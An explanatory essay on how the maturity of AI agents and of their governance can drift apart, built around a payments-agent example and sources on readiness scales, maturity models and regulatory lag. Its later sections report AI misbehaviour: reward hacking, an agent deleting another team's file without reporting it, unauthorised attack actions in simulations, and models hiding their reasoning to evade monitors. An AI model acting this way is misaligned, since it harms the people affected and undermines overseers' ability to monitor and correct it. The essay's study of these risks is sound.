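# Matching the maturity of AI technology and AI governance

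## What it means for technology and governance to be mature

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence have to develop both the AI systems and the arrangements for overseeing them. Different people often develop the two, at different speeds. An AI system may be able to do more than anyone is equipped to supervise, or an organisation may build heavy oversight to guard against things the technology cannot yet do. Engineers and managers describe both in terms of "maturity", a word that comes from aerospace and software engineering, where it has fairly exact meanings.

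Suppose a furniture importer and a building contractor license the same version of an AI agent to pay their suppliers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. This one reads invoices, matches them to orders and instructs the bank.

The importer sets up the agent much as in a worked example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating authority to agents. A manager delegates payments to approved suppliers, under limits of $5,000 and $25,000, and the agent never has free access to the bank account. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier without asking anyone. For a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, it can only prepare a proposal and send it to a person for approval. That approval covers only the one payment and does not change the agent's limits.

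The contractor gives the agent logins to email, purchasing, accounts and the bank. This can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity, according to *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS. The agent can now register a supplier, accept its invoice and pay it. Accountants assign these steps to different people so that no one person can steal or make a mistake unchecked.

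A forged $50,000 invoice arrives from an unknown supplier, and the agent accepts it as genuine. At the importer, a person sees the invoice before any money is sent, but the contractor pays it without that check. The agent made the same mistake in both places, so whether it is safe depends on where it is used.

### Capability, reliability and readiness

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and tools. Both firms bought the same capability, but they differ in authority exposure, meaning the data, systems and decisions that a deployed AI system can reach or act on. Exposure depends on how the system is installed, and an administrator can reduce it in an afternoon without changing the model.

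A technology's maturity is how far someone has shown that it works reliably under the conditions in which people will use it. A very capable system can still be immature, because it may do a task once but not dependably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by giving 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were.

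Their measure of consistency shows why a success rate is not enough. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average across tasks. Two agents might each get 90% of invoices right. One handles nine kinds of invoice perfectly and always fails on foreign-currency ones. Its consistency is 1, and the firm can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk. The other fails at random on one run in ten, whatever the invoice. Its consistency is 0.64, and the firm can't safely leave any kind of invoice to it.

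The researchers found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across models released in the 24 months to mid-2026. It rose moderately on a simulated customer-service desk and hardly at all on a set of open-ended assistant tasks. The newest models broke rules less often, but the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone buying a payments agent. The size of the lag is uncertain because the study covers only two benchmarks (standard tests) and the customer-service one used only 26 tasks, but the distinction between capability and reliability still holds.

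Engineers measure this kind of maturity with technology readiness levels. A NASA researcher devised the first such scale in 1974, with seven levels that were not formally defined until 1989, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a manual from the audit office of the US Congress. The scale now has nine levels. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means that scientists have observed and reported the basic principles, as shown by a peer-reviewed publication. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 7, a prototype works in the operational environment. At level 9, the system has flown, as shown by the documented results of its mission. A payments agent that has only processed invented invoices on a test server would be at roughly level 4, even if its demonstration was impressive.

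Because each level has exit criteria, the scale also works as a series of gates. In this subject, a gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if someone has produced specified evidence about the system and its oversight. NASA's criteria cover only the system. None of the nine levels addresses who may use it, on whose authority, or who can stop it, and the closest requirement is for ongoing engineering support at level 9. The scale measures how demanding a setting the technology has already worked in. GAO adds that a readiness assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project or judge whether the project can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

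Readiness therefore depends on the use as well as the product. An agent with a long record of paying furniture suppliers has no such record in a hospital. A system is also only as ready as its least mature part, and *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), which adapts the scale to AI, rates systems this way. A payments system with an excellent model is still immature if its supplier register is full of duplicates.

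The original scale also fits AI awkwardly because NASA designed it for deterministic hardware and software. AI systems depend on their data, vary from run to run and may degrade unpredictably once their inputs shift, according to the review of earlier work in *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying AI readiness automatically. They can also change without any decision by the firm that uses them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments by autonomous agents, gives the example of a tool update that alters what an agent does while its mandate stays the same. A level 9 rating for an AI system therefore describes it only as of the date it was assessed. In response, some newer frameworks add governance and human readiness to the technical levels.

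### Governance on paper and in practice

Governance here means the rules, people, tests, technical controls and powers of intervention that an organisation or state uses to oversee AI. The breadth matters because firms asked about their governance tend to present only their rules.

Suppose the building contractor has a written policy that two people must approve any payment above $10,000, but the agent has no access to the policy and no software enforces it. In *CAGE-1*, a technical report on evaluating company agents, Sure (2026) observes that company policies are often not in a form that an AI system can execute, and that a policy applied only after the agent has produced its response is applied too late. In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the firm's approval threshold is satisfied. Whatever holds the instruction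 back is a control, whereas even a complete log of the payment only records that the money was sent.

Sure offers this as a design principle and has no field data on how often firms fall short of it. Older figures suggest that many do. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022 about 76% of large companies made commitments on AI ethics, employed staff for it or spoke publicly about it. Only 9% documented their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents. These figures predate most agents and should not be taken as current, but they show how far companies' practice can fall short of their promises.

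Governance maturity is how far governance works in practice, consistently and with evidence, as opposed to existing on paper. The idea comes from software. In 1986 the US government wanted a way to judge its software contractors, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on one. Watts Humphrey, who had come to the institute from IBM, brought with him a framework that colleagues there had adapted from Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, which set out five stages in the adoption of quality practices. The result was the Capability Maturity Model. ("Capability" in that name refers to what an organisation can be expected to deliver, not to what a machine can do.)

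Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, named five maturity levels for software projects: initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. The levels also apply easily to checking an agent's payments. At the initial level, whoever is on duty looks into payments that seem odd. At the repeatable level, staff repeat what worked last quarter. At the defined level, every office in the firm follows one documented procedure. At the managed level, the firm counts how many bad payments the procedure misses, and at the optimizing level it uses those counts to change the procedure.

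Organisations at low and higher levels behave differently, and *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) proposed a simple way to observe this. An organisation at the bottom level may have formal procedures but no mechanism to ensure that anyone uses them, so the best test is to watch it in a crisis. People must follow the right procedure even then, and should not follow a wrong one at any time. For the importer, the test is whether the $50,000 payment still waits for a person on the last day of the quarter, with 400 invoices in the queue and a supplier on the phone.

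Practices also have to outlast the people who introduced them. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, Humphrey recalled an early assessment of a military software organisation. Its commander, a colonel, acted on the findings, then was promoted and left. Six or seven successors over the next five or six years did nothing with the action plan, so the improvement remained only in the organisation's documents.

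A start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it had working processes for AI ethics but no written company-wide policy, and it feared that a maturity model would mark it down for this. The concern is partly fair, since a small firm whose owner personally looks at every unusual payment may have better oversight than a bank with a thick manual. But unwritten practice is fragile, as the colonel's story shows, and a firm that relies on it should expect to lose it when someone resigns.

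Compliance means meeting a stated list of requirements, and people easily mistake it for maturity. They have done so since the model was introduced. Paulk and colleagues complained that people too often treated the framework's accompanying questionnaire as the framework itself. Humphrey insisted in the interview that the model was meant to motivate people to improve, not to measure organisations, and that later use had moved far from that purpose. Maturity scores for AI governance have the same problem. The contractor could satisfy every item on a list written before agents existed and still have nothing that stops the forged invoice.

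Paulk and colleagues estimated that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and each later step about two. Those estimates come from large government contractors and may not suit a firm that needs one approval rule, but they illustrate lead time, the time between deciding to build a control or institution and having it work. Humphrey warned that an organisation at the repeatable level relies on its history of similar work, which a new technology can make irrelevant. A finance department that has checked human clerks well for twenty years is in this position when the agent arrives.

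The model leaves out a great deal, as its designers acknowledged, including expertise in a particular field, the choice of technology, and how to hire and keep competent people. Level 1 organisations also often make products that work. A more serious omission for AI is that a maturity level describes how well an organisation runs its process but does not measure whether the process is adequate to the danger. For example, a firm's monthly check on an AI agent can be consistent, well documented and carefully measured, yet too infrequent if the agent can empty an account in a minute.

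### How much governance a system needs

Required governance is the governance that a system needs, given its capability, its authority exposure and the scale of its use. Regulators already reason in similar terms. Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The government asks organisations to weigh factors including an agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope and reversibility of its actions, its autonomy and the complexity of its task, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*.

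Each of the three determinants can raise the requirement by itself. An agent that only matches invoice numbers can go wrong in a few ways, which a firm can list. If it can also write emails and its own scripts, it can go wrong in ways that nobody listed. Exposure affects how much harm a mistake does. On the related issue of autonomy, Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Scale increases the number of mistakes. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, a firm that pays 200 invoices a month will see a mistake about every five months, and a bookkeeper can catch it. A firm that pays 200,000 will see about 200 mistakes a month, and no bookkeeper can read every invoice to find them.

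The same governance can therefore be enough for one use and too little for another. If the importer's bookkeeper reviews all of the agent's payments each Friday, that is probably adequate while the agent pays only approved suppliers in amounts under $5,000, because an overpaid supplier will usually return the money or credit it to the next order. But if someone then lets the agent change suppliers' bank details to save time, a fraudster can redirect a payment on Monday and disappear before the Friday review. The review is as mature as before, but the agent's new permission requires more governance. A tiered scheme like the one in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* is meant to adjust oversight to such changes. Small pre-approved payments go through automatically, while a new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions goes to a person, and a severe anomaly suspends the agent's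 authority.

A governance gap is the amount by which actual governance falls short of required governance. Excess governance is governance whose burden outweighs the risk it removes, or that addresses abilities the technology does not have. A firm can have both problems at once, so they are not opposite ends of a single scale. For example, it might require three signatures for a $40 order of printer paper and none for a change of bank details.

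With capability on one side and governance on the other, there are four pairings.

| Pairing | Example with a payments agent | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | A crude invoice reader suggests entries, and a bookkeeper glances at them | Little benefit and little harm, as long as exposure stays small |
| Capability ahead | The contractor's agent holds every login and pays alone | A governance gap |
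| Governance ahead | A committee reviews each draft entry from the crude invoice reader | Excess governance, unless a stronger agent is about to arrive and the firm is preparing for it |
| Both high | The importer's agent pays within enforced limits, and staff test the limits | Wider use becomes defensible, until capability, exposure or scale grows again |

*A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (Larsen, 2021) maps whole fields, such as facial recognition, in a similar way. It rates the digital side of a field (the maturity of the technology, its data and its autonomy) separately from the institutional side (standards, rules and regulations). A field counts as established if both sides are well developed and emerging if neither is. The grid is a rough tool at either scale because it doesn't show exposure, which can turn a harmless-looking "both low" into a serious gap. For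 example, the crude invoice reader will make wrong payments if it is given the bank login.

### Developer, deploying organisation and state

So far, "governance" has meant governance by the two firms. But the agent's developer and the state also govern it, and each party has powers that the others lack.

The developer tests the model, decides whether to release it and can correct or withdraw it. A developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the agents built on them, can also practise pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capability advances so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The developer cannot set the contractor's bank limits and will normally not know them. The deploying organisation controls exposure and can require a person to approve a payment, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model. The state can place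 duties on both, using instruments that vary in force. According to MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore framework is guidance that recommends measures to organisations. A government that publishes guidance may not know whether firms follow it, so the distinction between paper and practice applies to governments too.

For this reason, a single rating of the maturity of "AI governance" is not very useful. The $50,000 would still have been lost even if the most careful laboratory had built the contractor's agent. The importer may run its controls well but still depend on the developer to tell it about a new model version. Without that notice, it would be relying on test results from an old version of its agent. Even if both firms and the developer do their work properly, fraudsters can send the same forged invoice to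 many other companies if nobody in the country collects reports of such frauds.

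## Why governance tends to fall behind

The building contractor could give its payments agent every login in a day. Writing an approval rule, building it into the bank connection and finding someone to answer the approval requests would have taken longer. Industries and countries face the same gap in speed, and scholars described it long before anyone sold AI agents. Two ideas from that work, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma, still shape the discussion of AI governance. They sound similar but have different implications for when to act.

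### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the mismatch between how fast technology changes and how fast law and other institutions change. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). According to Marchant, the mismatch leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without any meaningful oversight.

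A chapter in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) describes two separate weaknesses. Legislators often write rules as if circumstances will not change, and the institutions that could update those rules are slowing down.

The US Clean Air Act shows the first weakness. In 1990 Congress imposed requirements on states that exceeded the existing ozone limit, and made them tougher the further a state was over it. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way it measured ozone against it, so the scale of requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. Some AI rules may age in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes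 that some governance schemes use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra care. Developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

The Delaney Clause is an example of how long an outdated rule can last. This 1958 amendment to US food law banned any additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals would cause cancer at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts insisted that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did not do so until 1996. The clause was too strict, which shows that slow institutions can prolong excess governance as well as governance gaps.

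Marchant calls evidence of this kind anecdotal, and researchers still disagree about how much US rulemaking has slowed and why. Governance also does not always lag. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, one respondent called the claim that regulation lags "an old argument and not universally true", because regulation sets expectations that new technologies have to meet. The accountants' rule that one person should not both register a supplier and pay it is much older than AI agents but still applies to them. Rules about technical details, such as an amount of computing power, are more likely to go out of date.

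Slow institutions need to start early and use whatever they can put in place quickly. Marchant recommends beginning with "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled that 15 years earlier, some people had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021, the United States still had no law specific to it. But soft law can easily go unimplemented. Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. Successful soft law tends to be enforced indirectly. For example, top journals require stem cell researchers to show that they follow agreed standards, which gives them a strong reason to comply.

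### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, businesses have invested in the technology and other people have arranged their work around it.

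The contractor would face this dilemma even if the law stayed the same. In the first month it can easily switch the agent off, but it has little idea how the agent will fail. Three years later it has seen many of the failures, but its payment clerks have left and nobody remembers the manual procedure, so the contractor couldn't pay its suppliers if it switched the agent off.

A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what rules to write when a technology first appeared. With the Delaney Clause, by contrast, regulators knew for decades what was wrong with the rule but could not get it changed.

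The dilemma is therefore a reason to be cautious about acting early, since early rules are partly guesses. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, this meant keeping several technical options open, avoiding large fixed costs and favouring many small units over a few big ones, which sacrifices some economies of scale. For the contractor, Collingridge's approach might mean trying the agent in one office, on a short contract, while the clerks are still employed. The approach is compatible with Marchant's advice to start early if the early steps are easy to undo.

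Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose effects chemists understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power also have good safety records, despite complex risks that are hard to calculate, because a limited number of technically competent organisations build several layers of protection into their equipment and routines.

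The article places AI among the harder cases for governance. "AI" covers many different activities whose risks depend heavily on how people use them, so a single rule for all of them can easily fail to address the risks it was written for. This difficulty applies to some AI risks more than others. Firms have dealt with forged invoices for generations, so a contractor that gives one AI agent every login cannot reasonably blame the technology's novelty when a forged invoice succeeds.

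### What causes the delay

**Missing knowledge.** The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on weak evidence may produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Better testing would help, but tests before release often fail to predict what happens afterwards. In one study the report cites, language models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

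Some of the missing knowledge exists only inside the companies that build the models. Developers know what safety problems arose during training and how a model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Governments may also be collecting the wrong figures. Liu (2026) notes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that official statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers but do not show which tasks the robots have taken over or whether they run on general-purpose AI models.

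Not every failure comes from a lack of knowledge, however, so more research would not close the whole gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, warns that some kinds of incident may persist even though established technical practice could prevent them.

**Time to decide, hire and build.** An institution that knows about a problem still needs time to respond. Liu proposes measuring this delay from when someone verifies a warning sign to the first substantive response, such as a change in an enforceable duty or the start of a formal regulatory review. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The delays can be long. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the head of an industry body for frontier developers complains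 that the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years. The European Union's AI Act has generally applied since August 2026, but after amendments that year, its core requirements for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Institutions also need people who understand the technology, and the *International AI Safety Report* says some institutions struggle to build that capacity. Even specialists have trouble keeping up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its standard evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks and that it skips some models because its capacity is limited. Since May 2026 it has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure the strongest agents, so evaluators have to rebuild their tests as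 well as run them.

**Competition.** A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries will not slow down. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers binding international agreement on many aspects of AI close to impossible at present, partly because geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to observe limits on military uses. Knowledge and staff do not solve this problem, because developers could all know which extra tests to run and still be afraid to run them alone.

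Competition can also favour safety. The *Singapore Consensus* cites business polling and research indicating that worries about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to adopting AI, especially agents. A developer that can show its agent is dependable may therefore win customers. This incentive is strongest when the customer would suffer the harm, as the contractor would if its agent paid a forged invoice. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as a person whose face appears in a fabricated intimate image.

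**Benefits come before harms.** *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a typical pattern in which an innovation's benefits are expected, concrete and immediate, and go to identifiable people. The harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and society shares them. The contractor saves on wages in the first month, while a serious fraud might not happen for a year. In the meantime, a manager who must justify the cost of controls can point only to losses that have not occurred.

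The pattern also affects how people interpret uncertainty. The same article describes research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can sustain. Political pressure leads people to favour optimistic estimates, so fleets catch too much even where laws are meant to restrain them. A firm might similarly treat six months without a fraud as proof that its agent is safe.

As a result, governments often act only after a disaster. Chatham House points out that the Chernobyl accident led to international nuclear safety norms and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks, although experts had understood both risks for years. It adds that crises do not reliably produce good governance, and the quality of the response depends on what people prepared beforehand. Marchant notes that after a crisis prompts legislatures to act, they may not return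 to the subject for years or decades.

### The arithmetic of lead time

A simple calculation shows why even moderate delays matter when a technology improves exponentially. Suppose that a measure of AI capability doubles every D months and that a control takes L months to build. The measure doubles L/D times while people are building the control. When the control is ready, capability has therefore grown by a factor of

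2^(L/D).

| Lead time of the control | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The seven-month column uses the trend that METR (2026) reports from its original data for 2019 to 2025, and the four-month column shows the effect of faster growth. A 24-month lead time is not extreme, since moving up one level of the Capability Maturity Model can take about as long.

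Shortening the lead time has a large effect because the growth factor depends on it exponentially. If capability doubles every four months, cutting the lead time from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth factor from 64 to 8. Slowing the doubling time to eight months would have the same effect, since the growth factor depends only on the ratio of lead time to doubling time.

The lead time, L, also includes the time before construction starts. If a firm needs four months to notice a problem, two to agree on a response and six to build it, L is 12 months, even though the project plan covers only the last six. A firm that built and tested the control in advance avoids most of this delay.

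A doubling on a benchmark doesn't mean that risk has doubled, though. METR measures how long a task an agent can be expected to complete half the time, based on the hours a human expert would need. Most of its tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. A rise from two hours to four also leaves authority exposure unchanged, since an agent without access to a bank account still can't withdraw money from it.

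Risk can also rise faster than benchmark results. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes an expert ten hours. An agent that can usually manage only half-hour tasks will almost never succeed, and doubling that to an hour will make little difference. After a few more doublings, it could succeed half the time. The factor of 8 or 64 is therefore best treated as a warning that a control's assumptions may be out of date by the time the control works.

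Some controls depend more than others on assumptions about a system's weaknesses. A filter built to catch the typical mistakes of last year's model may be useless against this year's. A $5,000 payment limit enforced by the bank should work equally well on a much more capable agent, unless the agent finds a way around it. When controls take a long time to put in place, this is a reason to prefer limits on what a system can reach over controls that rely on its weaknesses.

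### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

The calculation compares governance with capability, but capability affects most people only when someone puts it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will limit how fast AI transforms society.

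Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), makes the argument at greater length and holds that in safety-critical fields AI spreads decades after it is invented. Liu finds similar obstacles in robotics, where firms have to buy machines, certify their safety and redesign their workplaces. If this is right, the doubling time that matters for many harms is that of adoption, which may be much longer than four or seven months, and institutions have more time to adapt than the table suggests.

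The argument is strong where AI takes effect through large organisations. A hospital cannot reorganise its wards each time a developer releases a model, and its managers can refuse to use a new system until they have tested it and trained staff. Regulators in such fields have time to learn from early users before they write detailed rules.

It is much weaker for uses that do not have to wait for society to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Their staff can use a new model for programming or research before customers see it. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that agents can yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers agents produced in their first tests. But an agent that a laboratory has given access to important code and computers could do damage even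 if it cannot write a good paper.

Criminals do not have to wait for a procurement committee or staff training before they use AI to forge invoices, for example, and their targets can be vulnerable even if they have never adopted AI. Anyone can download some capable models and run them outside their developers' control, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. Kapoor and colleagues largely accept this point. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on making models behave well and restricting access to them.

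Slow adoption also gives less protection once an organisation has adopted a system. The importer may have spent months connecting its agent to the accounts and the bank, but the developer can replace the model behind it overnight. Liu expects the same in robotics, where once the machines are in place, software updates could spread improvements faster than regulators can adjust.

Some of the obstacles that slow adoption are themselves forms of governance. Clinical trials, for example, take years partly because regulators require evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues want faster drug testing so that patients benefit sooner, and they say more generally that institutions need serious reform. Such reforms may be worthwhile, but by speeding up adoption they would leave governance less time to catch up.

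The time available to prepare oversight therefore depends on who is using the AI and for what. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a system has five years to prepare its oversight. A laboratory whose staff start using a new model as soon as it finishes training needs its oversight ready by that day.

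## Strong AI under weak governance

A more powerful AI system under the same weak oversight seems bound to be more dangerous. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People give more capable AI systems more authority.
2. Those systems still fail, or people misuse them, at some rate.
3. Governance decides whether anyone notices a failure and contains it before it does serious damage.

These premises don't quite imply the conclusion people draw from them, that expected harm rises when capability grows and governance does not. If a stronger agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per task, a firm could give it more work and still lose less money. The conclusion therefore depends on how large each effect is, as well as on whether each premise is true.

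### Do people give stronger systems more authority?

Large companies have already given AI a good deal of authority. In a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, more than half said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

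However, the survey does not show that authority follows capability. The share was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for tools that write text or code, and 56% for robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps and is far less capable than a modern language model. Managers may let this software run alone because they can predict what it will do.

Systems also gain authority without any manager deciding to grant it. In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools, but many had already been using them for months. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) uses this case to illustrate "speed asymmetry", a version of the pacing problem in which employees adopt tools faster than their own organisation can write rules. It also describes a "governance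 vacuum", in which a public body's IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a formal remit, but none covers a clerk who pastes a file into a chatbot. The paper's analysis is conceptual and has yet to be tested through interviews and case studies, but it identifies a way for exposure to grow that a list of approved systems would miss.

Greater capability can also lead a developer to restrict a system. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. A model gets this rating if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely by itself. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model. The first premise therefore describes a tendency that a developer or a customer can resist.

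### Do stronger models fail less often?

Some stronger models do fail much less often, at least on ordinary work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents reward hack, which means taking a shortcut that appears to complete a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

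In Faisal's example of cheating, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. No one had attacked the agent or asked it for anything harmful.

Capability explains only part of the gap between those two models. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a company's training methods matter too. Comparing models from the same company partly controls for this. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which is newer and stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated far less often, in 8.0% of runs. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan added to the tracker within a week of Neon, cheated in 18.6%, so a buyer can't assume that a recent model behaves well.

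A model's failure rate also depends on the task, so a firm can't apply a single figure to every use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined an earlier version of Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised attack actions more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions, and another language model simulated the whole setting, so no one was harmed. These findings don't contradict Gray Swan's, which came from a different version of the model doing different work.

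The damage from each failure may also grow. The Decoder reports a warning from AISI that even if models cheat no more often, more capable ones may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but it also broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The network had no security team, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start, so the test doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company. But a model with this ability could do much more damage in one bad run than a weak model could.

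Low rates need similarly careful interpretation when the problem is misuse. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that notices the first few can close the account. The risk therefore depends on the developer's monitoring as well as the model.

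### Can overseers still notice the failures?

Many organisations use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm or refer it to a person. AISI calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that such a monitor can detect its undesirable behaviour.

AISI has tracked this property in the tests it runs before companies release their models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the features that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when they are asked to control it. In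 simulations where AISI told models to escape, recent models were also more likely to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

This makes the third premise more worrying. The argument assumes that governance stays the same while capability grows, but an unchanged monitor can become less effective because a newer model gives it less to read. AISI predicted this in *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews. The December results measured part of the predicted effect.

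These results don't show that monitoring has stopped working. AISI sometimes instructs models to misbehave, which tests monitoring more harshly than ordinary office work would. Some controls don't depend on reading a model's reasoning, such as a payment limit enforced by the bank.

Someone must also respond to what a monitor finds. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 66% of security operations teams said they could not keep up with the volume of alerts. Such a team may stop very few failures even if its monitors record all of them.

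### When expected harm rises

The argument becomes more exact if its parts are multiplied together. Suppose that an agent does N tasks a month and fails at a share f of them, that controls catch a share c of the failures in time, and that each remaining failure costs s on average. The expected harm is

N × f × (1 − c) × s.

The table applies this to the building contractor from earlier, with invented figures. It assumes the contractor has since hired a clerk who checks payments.

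| | Old agent | Better agent, same job | Better agent, wider job | Wider job, weaker checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments a month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Average loss per missed error | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $2,000 | $200 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

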